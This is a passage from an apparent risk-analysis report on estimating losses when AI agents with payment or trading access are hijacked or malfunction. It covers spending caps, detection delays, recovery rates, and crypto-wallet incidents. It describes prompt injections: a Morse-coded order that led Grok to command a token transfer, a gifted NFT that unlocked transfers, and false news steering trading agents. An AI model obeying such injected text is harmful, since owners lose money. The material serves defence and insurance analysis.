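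The formula's estimate is too high in every row, probably because the one-attempt rate is an average over scenarios, some easy to attack and others nearly impossible. Repeated attempts soon succeed in the easy scenarios but add few successes in the rest.

In Anthropic's test of coding agents, successful attacks clustered in certain scenarios. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded when the model reasoned before acting. If those roughly 45 successes in 8,000 attempts had been spread at random, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one, but only 13 did. In a similar test of screen control, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all of them in one of the 14 scenarios. Assuming an equal number of attempts in each scenario, the rate in that one was about 7.6%. A company whose agent works under conditions like those in that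 scenario should use the 7.6% rate, though it may have no way of knowing that they match.

Suppose one company in ten has a weakness that lets each attack succeed 2% of the time, and the other nine are immune. The average success rate is 0.2%. After 1,000 attacks on each company, the formula with the average rate predicts that 86% of them will have been hijacked at least once. The true share is 10%, because only the weak companies can be hijacked. The total number of successful attacks is the same either way, so the weak companies suffer about 20 each. When attack outcomes are dependent in this way, the average company is less likely to be hijacked at all, but a company that has been hijacked once is much more likely to be hijacked again.

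### What a yearly frequency needs

To get from a success rate to a frequency, an analyst has to know how many attacks reach the agent:

successful attacks per year = attacks that reach the agent per year × success rate per attack

Suppose 20 attacks a year (an invented number) reach the bill-paying agent. At Opus 5's one-attempt rate of 0.2%, the company should expect 0.04 successful attacks a year, or one every 25 years. At GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1%, it should expect 0.62 a year, or about one every 19 months. But if 2,000 attacks arrive each year, it should expect four successes a year at the 0.2% rate. The 2% yearly chance in the earlier example would fit ten attacks a year at 0.2% each.

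System cards report the success rate to a tenth of a percentage point or better, but an estimate of the number of attacks can be wrong by a factor of 100. Zscaler's discovery of live websites that target agents, for example, does not show how often a given company's agent visits one. The number of attacks also depends only loosely on the number of attackers because, as Anthropic notes, one hidden command on a public page can affect any agent that reads it. An agent that handles invoices from 50 known suppliers should therefore meet far fewer attacks than one that searches the open web.

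An attacker's choice of target also depends on what they stand to gain, not just on how likely the attack is to succeed. A hijacked payment agent sends money directly to the thief. The forger in Wang and Saxena's study can post a fake headline for less than a cent and change most agents' decisions, but needs capital and a brokerage account to profit from the resulting trades. Payment agents may therefore attract more attacks even though each attack is less likely to work, while an attacker who only wants to cause chaos would choose the trading agents.

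Tests usually give every scenario equal weight, but attackers can choose their targets. In Wang and Saxena's main test, the average success rate of false information ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. That gap was wider than the one between the strongest and weakest types of false information. An attacker who can choose the stock will do better than the 62% average, but has to write a new post for each target, because a story about one company changed a trade in another only 7% of the time.

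Attackers in Anthropic's adaptive tests can practise on the scenarios they are scored on and make many attempts at no risk. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and that each attempt raises the chance that someone notices. These differences would make the published rates too high for an ordinary deployment. Tests that use a fixed list of old attacks produce rates that are too low, as CAISI's 11% was.

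During the year, attackers also adapt to defences, as Nagaraj and Lee warn, and developers respond with new models. In the coding test, the attack success rate fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5. Developers also replace the tests. Anthropic stopped reporting one older benchmark because its models had been at or near the top score for several releases, and OpenAI dropped two for similar reasons. An insurer therefore can't treat success rates from successive system cards as a time series and project next year's rate from them.

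The owner of an agent can start counting attacks by using filters that inspect incoming text for hidden instructions and record how many they find. This count is a minimum for the number of prompt injections that arrive, because the filters will fail to recognise some, and it will not include fake news at all.

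## Limits, detection delay and recovery: the assumptions that move the figure most

After a successful attack, the loss depends largely on how much the agent's limits let it send, how long it runs and how much of the money comes back. A company can usually work out the loss rate from its agent's tools and normal speed, but these three inputs are assumptions about what software, staff, banks and thieves will do during an attack. A mistake in one can change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

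### What each kind of limit covers

A company can set a cap per action, per period, per customer or per agent. The table shows how much an attacker could still take under one cap of each kind (all figures are invented).

| Cap | Attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per payment | 400 false payments | $200,000 |
| $25,000 per day | Nobody notices for three days | $75,000 |
| $100 in refunds per customer | 600 fake customer accounts | $60,000 |
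| $20,000 per agent | One false invoice reaches ten agents | $200,000 |

In all of these cases, the attacker stays within the cap and increases the loss by multiplying something the cap does not count. Only a cap on the total, across all periods, customers and agents, sets the exposure in the basic formula. The usefulness of a per-customer cap depends on how easily the attacker can open new accounts, and the cap does very little if opening one takes only an email address.

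A daily cap limits the rate of loss, but the total keeps growing until someone stops the agent. At $25,000 a day, the agent loses about $17 a minute on average, however fast it can pay. The loss also depends on how the cap defines a day. Airwallex, a payments company, starts the daily limits on its cards at midnight UTC, which is early evening in New York. An attacker who begins just before then could take two days' allowance, or $50,000, within minutes. Three days without detection can also touch four calendar days, which raises the loss from $75,000 to $100,000. The card-issuing company Lithic avoids this problem by counting spending over the previous 24 hours, according to its *Spend Limits* documentation.

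Adding a monthly cap to a daily one limits the loss when a theft goes unnoticed for more than a few days. Lithic's default limits for an account are $1,250 a day and $5,000 a month, so an unnoticed thief reaches the monthly limit after four days. With the daily limit alone, the thief could take $37,500 in 30 days. A limit of zero blocks all spending on an account but means no limit on a card, so someone who set a card's limit to zero to freeze a hijacked agent would remove the card's cap.

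Spending can slightly exceed even a correctly set cap. Lithic warns that its running totals can lag behind actual spending, so in rare cases spending may exceed the limit. Stripe's *Spending controls* gives a similar warning about tips and fees that merchants add later. These overruns are probably small compared with the other uncertainties, unless the agent can send many payments at once.

### Two trading accidents

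Official investigations of two trading accidents show how limits and reaction times perform in a real emergency. In both accidents, software carried out a mistaken instruction faster than staff could respond, though neither involved an attacker or an AI agent.

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares across 349 stocks. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the firm, automatic controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm that would sell it in small pieces over the rest of the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order, and the mistake cost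 Citigroup $48 million.

The firm had a limit of $2 billion per stock, but the basket averaged about $1.3 billion per stock, so a large part of the order could get through. A limit on the whole basket would have blocked the entire order, and the firm's New York desk had used one since 2013.

The trader also saw 711 warnings in one window, which showed 18 at a time. Most were soft blocks, which a trader can override, and this trader overrode all of them. One soft block covered baskets above $100 million, but a price feed was down and the system could not calculate the basket's value, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). Soft blocks do not protect against a hijacked AI agent if the agent is the one responding to the warnings.

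The other accident happened at the US broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and old code on that server kept sending orders to the market after filling the customers' requests. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any control that would stop new orders.

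| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 212 small customer orders | $58 million sale |
| Unwanted trades | $3.5 billion bought and $3.15 billion sold short, net | $1.4 billion sold |
| Time until the orders stopped | 45 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Loss | $460 million | $48 million |
| Average loss per minute | $10.2 million | $3.4 million |
| Loss as a share of unwanted trades | 7% | 3% |

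The losses per minute are only averages, since both firms lost money through price movements rather than a steady outflow. The last row is more useful for estimating trading losses. Both firms lost a small fraction of what they had traded by mistake, and Citigroup's loss was tiny beside the $189 billion that reached its algorithm. Citigroup had chosen that algorithm to get a reasonable price over a whole day, but the algorithm's slowness also gave the trader time to react.

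Knight spent almost all of the 45 minutes trying to halt the system. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but they could not tell where the trades came from and had no written procedure for such an incident, so the technology team looked for the fault while the orders kept going out. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then made the same mistake. An estimate that assumes a constant loss rate would miss this kind of increase. Knight could also have acted before the market opened, because an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error, starting about an hour and a half earlier. The SEC found that nobody acted on them, partly because Knight had not designed them as alerts.

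At Citigroup, the trader noticed a strange position at 09:07, about ten minutes after the selling began, and needed several attempts to cancel the order. The teams responsible for catching such errors did worse. One employee, covering for staff on leave, did not pass on any of 284 alerts. Another team, whose monitoring system had filtered out most of the alerts, sent an email about the problem at 09:31, some 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later, the PRA reports. If the trader had not noticed the position and someone had acted on that email at once, the loss at the same average rate would have been about $120 million.

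### How long an attack runs unnoticed

The detection delay depends first on which record someone is watching, as a comparison with cloud computing shows. On Amazon's cloud service, AWS, the activity log records an action within minutes, but the action's cost can take up to 24 hours to appear in the billing data, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. AWS's budget alarms use the billing data, so they go off after the money is spent.

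InfoQ describes two cases in which a card charge revealed the problem before any AWS alarm did. In one, thieves stole access keys from a three-person agency and used them to run up a $14,000 charge for AI models in one day. The agency normally paid $10 to $15 a month. In the other, which involved no outsider, an agent with full access to its owner's AWS account rented far more computing power than its task needed, and the owner found out a day later from a $6,531 card charge.

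Other losses take longer to discover. A company that reconciles its accounts monthly may find a false payment weeks after it went out. If an attacker changes a supplier's bank details, the supplier will probably complain only once an invoice is overdue.

For the bill-paying agent that loses $2,000 a minute, an alarm based on the activity log might let the company stop it after five minutes, with a loss of $10,000. If the alarm relied on the next day's billing data, the company would lose the whole $200,000. With a $25,000 daily cap instead of a total cap, it would lose $25,000 if it stopped the agent within a day, but $750,000 if it didn't find out until a complaint arrived 30 days later. (These figures are also invented.) A daily cap therefore keeps the total loss small only if the company detects the problem quickly.

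The best recent measurements of detection times come from network break-ins. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers cases that the Google-owned security firm investigated in 2025. Intruders stayed in a network for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11 days in 2024. For espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs under false pretences, the median was 122 days. Victims first found the evidence themselves in 52% of all cases and heard about the break-in from the attackers in 14%.

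These figures apply only partly to agents. A spy tries to leave no trace, whereas a thief who empties an account leaves a low balance that someone will see. Mandiant also counts the time before the intruder does any harm, which is not part of the detection delay in a loss estimate. So 14 days is probably too long for an agent that sends large payments. It is more plausible for small false refunds that look like ordinary ones, or for altered bank details. Under a $25,000 daily cap, 14 days would mean a loss of $350,000, and 122 days a loss of just over $3 million.

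Attackers can also lengthen the detection delay. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, has handled thefts of the keys that companies use to pay for AI models. It warns that thieves with access to a privileged account can switch off the account's alerts and remove its billing limits. In some of its cases, criminals began using exposed keys within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before the victims found and contained the theft. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such thefts, and the figure describes severe cases, so it is better suited to estimating a tail loss than an average.

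### Why an average delay is not enough

The earlier calculations used a single time to stop the agent, such as 60 minutes. In practice, this time varies between incidents. If some incidents last long enough to reach the cap, multiplying the loss rate by the average time gives the wrong average loss.

Suppose that in every minute the agent is still running, there is the same chance that someone stops it. The time to stop then follows what statisticians call an exponential distribution. Let g be the loss rate, E the cap, and δ one divided by the mean time to stop. The probability that the agent is still running after t minutes is exp(−δt). In each of those minutes the company loses g, until the cap is used up at minute E/g. Adding up g × exp(−δt) from minute 0 to minute E/g gives:

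expected loss = (g/δ)(1 − exp(−δE/g))

For the bill-paying agent, g is $2,000 a minute, E is $200,000 and the mean time to stop is 60 minutes, so:

expected loss = $120,000 × (1 − exp(−100/60)) ≈ $97,300

Multiplying the rate by the mean time gives $120,000, which is too high for the average loss because the cap means that a five-hour incident costs no more than a 100-minute one. That figure is also a poor guide to bad incidents, because the company loses the full $200,000 in about 19% of cases.

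| Mean time to stop | Loss if every stop takes exactly that long | Average loss if the time varies | Chance of losing the full $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $60,000 | $57,900 | 4% |
| 60 minutes | $120,000 | $97,300 | 19% |
| 120 minutes | $200,000 | $135,700 | 43% |
| 180 minutes | $200,000 | $153,400 | 57% |

Letting response times vary also changes where it makes sense to spend money. Cutting the mean response time from 180 minutes to 120 saved nothing when times were fixed, but saves about $17,800 per incident when they vary, because more of the stops come before the money runs out. Doubling the cap to $400,000 made no difference when every stop took 60 minutes, but raises the average loss by about $18,400 when times vary around a mean of 60 minutes.

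The exponential distribution is not always a good assumption. Suppose the company stops nine attacks in ten after 10 minutes, but the tenth comes at night and runs for 510 minutes. The mean is still 60 minutes, but the average loss is $38,000, since nine incidents cost $20,000 each and the tenth costs $200,000. The same mean can therefore give an average loss of $38,000, $97,300 or $120,000, depending on the distribution. If an office is empty at night and at weekends, the durations of attacks on it probably follow the two-part pattern more closely than the exponential one, especially if attackers wait for those hours.

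*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a theoretical model in which a defender chooses safeguards and an attacker responds. In the model, spending on prevention makes compromises less likely to begin but does not shorten them, while spending on response makes long compromises rarer. In one comparison, a defender who could invest in faster response cut the expected compromise time from 0.79 to 0.30 and total costs from 6.57 to 4.10, in the model's units. The paper recommends reading the mean compromise time alongside the distribution of durations.

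In a hypothetical example, one company has a 10% chance of an attack that lasts 60 minutes on average, and another has a 1% chance of one that lasts 600 minutes on average. Both have a mean compromise time of 6 minutes. If they have the same loss rate, the same $200,000 cap on losses and exponentially distributed attack durations, the expected loss is about $9,700 for the first company and about $1,800 for the second. The second figure is lower because the cap excludes most of the loss that the longer attack would otherwise cause.

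### Getting the money back

The recovery rate depends heavily on how the money left. If an agent buys something with a company card, the company can dispute the charge through the bank that issued the card, and the merchant may have to return the money. The dispute could fail if the bank decides the company authorised its agent to buy. A refund that a customer-service agent sends to a card is harder to undo, because the money goes from the merchant to the cardholder. The retailer may be able to cancel the refund before it settles, but after that it has to get the money back from the customer.

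With a bank transfer, the sender's bank can ask the receiving bank to return the money. This works best while the money is still in the account, and a thief will usually try to move it quickly. No operator can cancel a confirmed blockchain payment, so the owner gets the money back only if the thief returns it or if someone who controls the funds, such as a crypto exchange, freezes them in time.

Suppose a company recovers 80% of fraudulent card payments, 30% of fraudulent bank transfers and none of its fraudulent blockchain payments (invented rates). A direct loss of $120,000 then becomes $24,000 by card, $84,000 by bank transfer or $120,000 by blockchain. The estimate for an agent that can use all three should not average the recovery rates, even weighted by the agent's normal payments, because the attacker will choose blockchain payments if the agent's permissions allow them.

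Recovery also depends on the detection delay. Suppose the bill-paying company can get back 60% of its transfers if it contacts the bank within an hour, but only 10% the next day. If it stops the agent after 60 minutes, it loses $48,000 of the $120,000 transferred. If it notices the next day, it loses $180,000 of the $200,000. The longer delay increases the direct loss by two thirds but almost quadruples the loss after recoveries.

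Recovery sometimes depends on a supplier's goodwill. InfoQ reports that the bill for the agent that rented too much computing power fell from $6,531 to $1,894 after negotiation, a recovery rate of 71%. But Unit 42 finds that victims of AI key theft have very little recourse against the bills. A cautious estimate would assume no recovery where it depends on goodwill.

### Losses that detection cannot repair

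If nobody can reverse a payment, noticing it does not bring the money back. Nagaraj and Lee turn this observation into a theorem. They consider a company that sets a limit on its tail loss, defined here as the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. Some sessions, a share p of the total, end in an irreversible loss of at least θ dollars. Even if detection and recovery removed every other loss, the tail loss would still be at least:

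θ × min(1, p/0.01)

If this amount is above the company's limit, the company cannot bring the tail loss within the limit, however much it spends on detection or recovery. In the paper's illustration, θ is $50,000, p is about 0.59% and the limit is $2,500. About 59% of the worst 1% of sessions therefore involve irreversible losses, so the average loss in the worst 1% is at least 59% of $50,000. This is almost $30,000, about twelve times the limit. The simulated tail loss was higher, about $148,000, because most simulated losses were well above the $50,000 minimum. In the paper's cheapest acceptable solution, the company makes about 99% of the irreversible actions impossible, even though prevention is the most expensive of the three safeguards.

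The theorem assumes that review cannot stop the irreversible action before it happens. The result depends mostly on this assumption, because detection then cannot affect the loss. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result weakens if review can block the action with some probability q, because the minimum loss is then multiplied by 1 − q. With their figures, it falls below the $2,500 limit once q reaches about 92%. A company that holds each large transfer until a person approves it may well block a higher share than that, provided the person actually checks the transfer. Nagaraj and Lee describe their assumption as a claim about how a particular system is built, which the system's owner has to defend case by case.

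The theorem is also of little use for analyzing an attack made up of many small actions. Suppose the bill-paying agent sends $500 blockchain payments and the company recovers nothing. Stopping it after 60 minutes still cuts the loss from $200,000 to $120,000, because detection prevents the later payments. Detection is useless only when the first irreversible action does most of the damage. A cap on each irreversible payment can therefore make detection useful by forcing the thief to take the money in many steps.

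### Escrow and underwriting

Another approach is to settle in advance who will pay. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Agentic Risk Standard for people who hire an agent from an outside provider. The team includes researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two agent-payment companies. The standard treats jobs differently depending on whether the agent needs access to the customer's money before anyone can check the result.

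Some jobs, such as writing a report, put only the fee at risk. For these, the standard uses escrow, in which a third party holds the fee and releases it to the provider only after the work passes a check. If the work fails, the customer gets the fee back.

Escrow does not protect the money in a trading or payment job, because the agent has to control that money while it works. The money may be gone before anyone checks the result. For these jobs, Hua and colleagues add an underwriter, which charges a premium and promises to reimburse the customer if the job fails in a way the contract covers. The underwriter may also require the provider to post collateral, assets the provider forfeits after such a failure.

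Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, describes an agent that is supposed to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars but loses it all on an unauthorised bet. Suppose the provider had posted $4,000 in collateral and the underwriter had covered the full amount (invented terms). The customer would recover the full $10,000, with $4,000 coming from the provider and $6,000 from the underwriter, but the total loss would still be $10,000. An estimate of the customer's loss could therefore fall to little more than the premium, while an estimate for the underwriter would have to include the $6,000.

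Setting the premium also requires an estimate of how likely such a loss is. The standard leaves that estimate to separate models for each kind of job, and Lichtenberg reports that the researchers acknowledge that pricing the risk accurately will be the main bottleneck. Until underwriters can do this, they will probably charge a lot or cover only small amounts.

The customer's protection also depends on the contract, which under the standard sets out what counts as success and how long the customer has to make a claim. Detection delay still matters because a customer who notices a theft after the deadline may get nothing. Attacks that use false information raise a harder problem. An agent that sells shares because of a fake headline may have followed its owner's instructions exactly, so an underwriter could argue that the job did not fail.

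## A trading or wallet agent that loses its owner's money

Three agents with cryptocurrency wallets have each lost between $100,000 and $450,000, according to news reports. In each case the money left in a single transfer. Stopping the agent afterwards could not have saved the money, so the direct loss depended on how much the agent could send in one transfer. Outsiders caused two of the losses, and the third resulted from the agent's own mistake.

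### Grok and Bankr, May 2026

Bankr lets people send and trade crypto tokens by writing posts on X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Nobody at xAI managed Grok's wallet, and whoever controlled Grok's account controlled the money, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

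On 4 May 2026, someone posted a payment order in Morse code, and Grok translated it. According to the reconstruction in CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok's public reply tagged Bankr's bot and asked it in plain English to send 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker's wallet. The bot treated the reply as a command and sent the tokens. The attacker later deleted the original post, so its exact wording is unknown.

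A digital membership card for Bankr's club had unlocked transfers from the wallet. John reports in *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* that the attacker had sent Grok this card as a gift. If so, an outsider raised the agent's permissions, and therefore its exposure, by giving it something.

Several limits that could have stopped the transfer were missing. An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored posts by Grok to stop one AI model from passing orders to another, but the developers lost this block when they rewrote the software. A spending limit, a list of approved recipients or a human confirmation could also have stopped the transfer. CryptoSlate notes that Bankr's documentation describes recipient lists, but with no administrator at xAI, it is unclear who would have turned one on for Grok.

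The thief moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them almost immediately. Bankr's founder says that about 80% of the funds came back. AMBCrypto's *AI-linked wallet drained via prompt injection in Bankr exploit* puts the share at 80% to 88%, paid in ether and in USDC, a token that tracks the dollar, and adds that official statements had not fully confirmed the details. At a value of $174,000 and a recovery rate of 80%, the formula gives:

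$174,000 × (1 − 0.80) = $34,800

The lowest reported value and the highest recovery rate give a loss of $18,000, while the highest value and the lowest rate give $40,000. Neither should serve as a typical loss. A group representing DRB holders says the thief offered to return the money only after the community had obtained his personal details, so a thief who had hidden his identity better might have returned nothing.

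Reports agree that there were 3 billion tokens but disagree on their value. BeInCrypto gives $150,000 in its headline and $174,000 in its text, CryptoSlate gives $155,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* lists one report at $150,000 and another at $200,000. These values imply prices between $0.000050 and $0.000067 per token. The reporters probably used prices from different moments.

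The recovery rate has a similar problem, because the thief sold the tokens and repaid in other currencies. Suppose he sold tokens quoted at $174,000 for $120,000 (an invented price) and returned 80% of the proceeds. The $96,000 he returned would be 55% of the quoted value, leaving a loss of $78,000, compared with $34,800 if he had returned 80% of the quoted value.

### AIXBT, March 2025

AIXBT is an AI agent that comments on crypto markets and has its own wallet. On 18 March 2025, an intruder got into its control dashboard and entered prompts that made it send away about 55 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. This account comes from *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked*, an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

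Any cap on transfers must have been either above 55 ether or one the intruder could change. A cap or a list of approved recipients that could not be changed from the dashboard would have limited the loss. The OECD entry does not mention any recovery of the money. The operators reported the thief's wallet, moved to new servers and changed their keys, work that counts as a secondary cost.

The amount is much less uncertain than in the Grok case. Poddar (2025), in *AiXBT token slides 6% after AI influencer suffers hack*, values 55.5 ether at about $104,000, and the OECD puts about 55 ether at around $100,000. Most of the difference comes from rounding. Ether trades in such large volumes that a thief can sell 55 ether at close to the quoted price.

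A separate token named after AIXBT fell 6% after the theft, but its holders bore that loss, so it should not be counted in the $104,000.

### Lobstar Wilde, February 2026

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built an agent called Lobstar Wilde. He gave it $50,000 in SOL, the Solana network's currency, and told it to make no mistakes. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money on X.

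On 22 February 2026, a stranger asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of the token and then sent the stranger its entire holding, some 52 million tokens. Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explained the cause in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. An earlier session had crashed because a tool call's name was longer than 200 characters. After the restart, the agent no longer knew that it already owned the gifted tokens. It checked its balance only after buying more, so it mistook all 52 million for the tokens it had just bought.

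The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* treats the case as a malfunction, and Pash, who at first suspected prompt injection, agrees. The stranger's story about the uncle may well have been false, but the request was for only $320, and the agent's mistake accounts for nearly all of the rest. CryptoRank's *Solana AI agent ‘Lobstar’ gives away meme tokens after social media request* raises the possibility that someone staged the transfer to promote the token. If so, the case does not belong in loss data.

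A cap of $500 per transfer would have stopped the payment, and so would software that compared the balance before and after the purchase. The amount Pash had deposited did not limit the possible loss, because gifted tokens raised the wallet's value at quoted prices from $50,000 to almost $500,000 without any decision by its owner. Anyone who relies on a small deposit to limit a crypto agent's possible losses therefore also needs a rule for money that arrives later.

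The recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes, so a quick reaction would have achieved little. The wallet still held more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend, because the publicity increased trading in the token and the agent earned a fee on each trade. Those fees came from other traders, so for a loss estimate they are new income, although Pash describes them as the lost money coming back.

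The reported loss depends on what the reporter was valuing:

| What the figure measures | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of the gifted tokens to the owner | $0 |
| What the recipient got for them | about $40,000 |
| The agent's own figure | $250,000 |
| Quoted price × quantity, in the OECD entry | $441,000 |
| Pash's figure | about $450,000 |
| The same tokens after the price had risen | almost $550,000 |

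The sale price and the later value come from SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) repeats the agent's figure of $250,000. The agent is a poor source, because it also wrote that it had meant to send $4, when the request was for 4 SOL. But its figure may have been right at some moment that day. If 5% of the supply was worth $250,000, all the tokens together were worth $5 million. At $441,000, they were worth $8.8 million. The total reached roughly $13 million within 24 hours, so the price was moving fast enough to produce both figures.

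### What a thinly traded token would fetch

The recipient's $40,000 was about 9% of the $441,000 that the quoted price implied. A quoted price applies to a small trade. Selling a large holding pushes the price down with each token, so the last tokens sell for much less than the first.

The effect is easy to calculate on exchanges where people trade against a pool of money and tokens instead of against each other. In the most common design, the pool sets its price so that the amount of money multiplied by the number of tokens stays constant. Suppose the pool holds R dollars, and someone sells tokens with a quoted value of V. Ignoring fees, the seller receives:

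proceeds = V × R / (R + V)

The seller gets almost the full quoted value if V is small compared with R, and half of it if V equals R. The proceeds can never exceed R, however many tokens the seller has, because R is all the money the pool holds.

According to CryptoRank, the Lobstar token had about $300,000 of liquidity at the time. Such figures usually count both sides of the pool, so about $150,000 would have been money and the rest Lobstar tokens. The table shows the formula's results for that pool.

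| Quoted value of the tokens sold | Proceeds | Share of quoted value |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $1,485 | 99% |
| $15,000 | $13,600 | 91% |
| $150,000 | $75,000 | 50% |
| $441,000 | $112,000 | 25% |
| $1,000,000 | $130,000 | 13% |

The recipient could never have sold the tokens for $441,000, and reportedly got even less than the $112,000 in the table. The pool may have been smaller at the time of the sale, or other holders may have seen the transfer and sold first.

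The owner of stolen tokens could have raised no more from a quick sale than the thief did, so the formula also gives a reasonable figure for the owner's loss. An owner who could have sold over several months might have received more if the price had held. Buying a large number of replacement tokens, however, pushes the price up, and nobody could have bought $441,000 worth at the quoted price from a pool that held only $150,000 worth. A contract that promises to replace lost tokens could therefore cost an insurer far more than one that pays their sale value.

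The same exposure formula should apply to an agent with a wallet full of obscure tokens. A thief can take every token, but the dollar exposure is what those tokens would fetch if sold together.

### When the agent trades instead of paying

None of these three agents lost its money through trading. An agent that can only place orders in a brokerage account cannot send money to a stranger, so its owner can lose money only through trading costs and prices moving against the trade.

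Wang and Saxena measured these losses by replaying two months of real prices for six stocks. The simulated account started with $10,000 of the owner's money and could borrow another $10,000. The agent traded day by day, and each order went through at the next opening price, so the agent could not use information from the future. The researchers then compared the account's final value with and without an attack.

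A single false news item made almost no difference to the result. The attacked account ended $30 higher on average after an item suggesting that the price would rise and $125 higher after one suggesting that it would fall. Ordinary price movements outweighed the effect of one forced trade. The agent's tendency to sell probably also limited the effect. In a separate test, the same agent chose to sell any stock it already held, at a profit or a loss, so it would not have kept an unwanted purchase for long.

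Wang and Saxena also simulated a campaign of repeated false news. The table shows the change in the final value of the account.

| Stock | Bullish campaign | Bearish campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +$45 |
| Microsoft | +$503 | $0 |
| Google | +$668 | −$783 |
| Meta | +$823 | +$353 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | −$799 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | −$670 |
| Average | +$1,309 | −$309 |

The bullish campaign made the owner richer on five of the six stocks. The false news forced the agent to buy, and most of these stocks then rose, which the attacker could not control. In the bearish campaign, the agent sold or stayed out of the market and missed gains it would otherwise have made. That −$309 is therefore partly profit the owner never received, and an insurer might refuse to pay for it.

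The averages are a poor guide to what would happen to other stocks in other months. Micron contributes more than half of the bullish total, and without it the average gain falls from $1,309 to $590. If the six stocks were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the average would run from a loss of about $700 to a gain of about $3,300 for the bullish campaign, and from a loss of about $840 to a gain of about $220 for the bearish one. These intervals are too narrow, because stocks that trade in the same two months tend to rise and fall together. Even so, both include zero, so the test can't show whether such campaigns make or lose money on average. It also can't show how bad a rare disaster would be.

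The bullish campaign did make the account riskier. Wang and Saxena found that it increased the maximum drawdown, the largest fall from the account's highest value, by 7.9 percentage points on average and by 16.7 points for Microsoft. The Microsoft account still finished $503 ahead, but an owner who had needed to withdraw the money during the fall could have taken a substantial loss.

Rizvani and colleagues, cited by Wang and Saxena, found a much larger effect from one day of false news. They altered the day's headlines with look-alike characters and hidden text, which cut a trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points, or $1,770 on a $10,000 account. This does not contradict the small average effects in the six-stock test, because the figure is a maximum and the system combined a price forecast with a reading of the news.

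### Building an estimate for induced trades

A forced purchase has three costs:

loss = price impact on entry + position × adverse price movement + exit cost

The position is the owner's money multiplied by the leverage the account allows and the share of buying power the agent uses. In Wang and Saxena's test, that was $10,000 × 2 × 0.8 = $16,000. Price impact is the amount by which an order worsens its own price. They put it at $5 to $20 for an order of this size in a thinly traded stock, and less for the six companies in their test. The exit cost is the price impact of closing the position, plus fees.

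The table compares a large stock with a small crypto token. All the figures except the position are invented, though the $10 costs fall within Wang and Saxena's range.

| | Large stock | Small crypto token |
|---|---|---|
| Position | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Price impact on entry | $10 | $320 |
| Adverse price movement | 5%, or $800 | 15%, or $2,400 |
| Exit cost | $10 | $480 |
| Loss | $820 | $3,200 |
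| Loss as a share of $10,000 | 8% | 32% |

Most of the loss comes from the price movement, which is also the hardest part to estimate. If the false news affects only the agent, the price is as likely to move in the owner's favour as against it, roughly speaking. The average loss is then close to the trading costs, and the risk lies in how widely the results spread around that average. For a stock whose price typically moves by 2% a day (an invented figure), the spread after t days is about:

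$16,000 × 2% × √t

The standard deviation of trading results is $320 after one day, about $720 after five trading days and about $2,070 after two months. If price changes followed a normal distribution, losses in the worst 1% of cases would be at least 2.33 times these amounts, or about $740, $1,670 and $4,830. Extreme price moves are more common than a normal distribution predicts, so these last three figures are probably too low. How quickly the agent is stopped still matters, but less than in a steady theft, because doubling the holding period increases the standard deviation by only about 40%.

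False news that also moves the market makes the trade worse on average. Wang and Saxena use a typical gain of 16% for the shares of a company that receives a takeover offer. If a fake offer has already lifted the price by 16% when the agent buys $16,000 of shares, and the price returns to its old level after a denial, the owner loses about $2,200. The six-stock test could not produce this kind of loss because it used historical prices, which the fake headlines had not affected.

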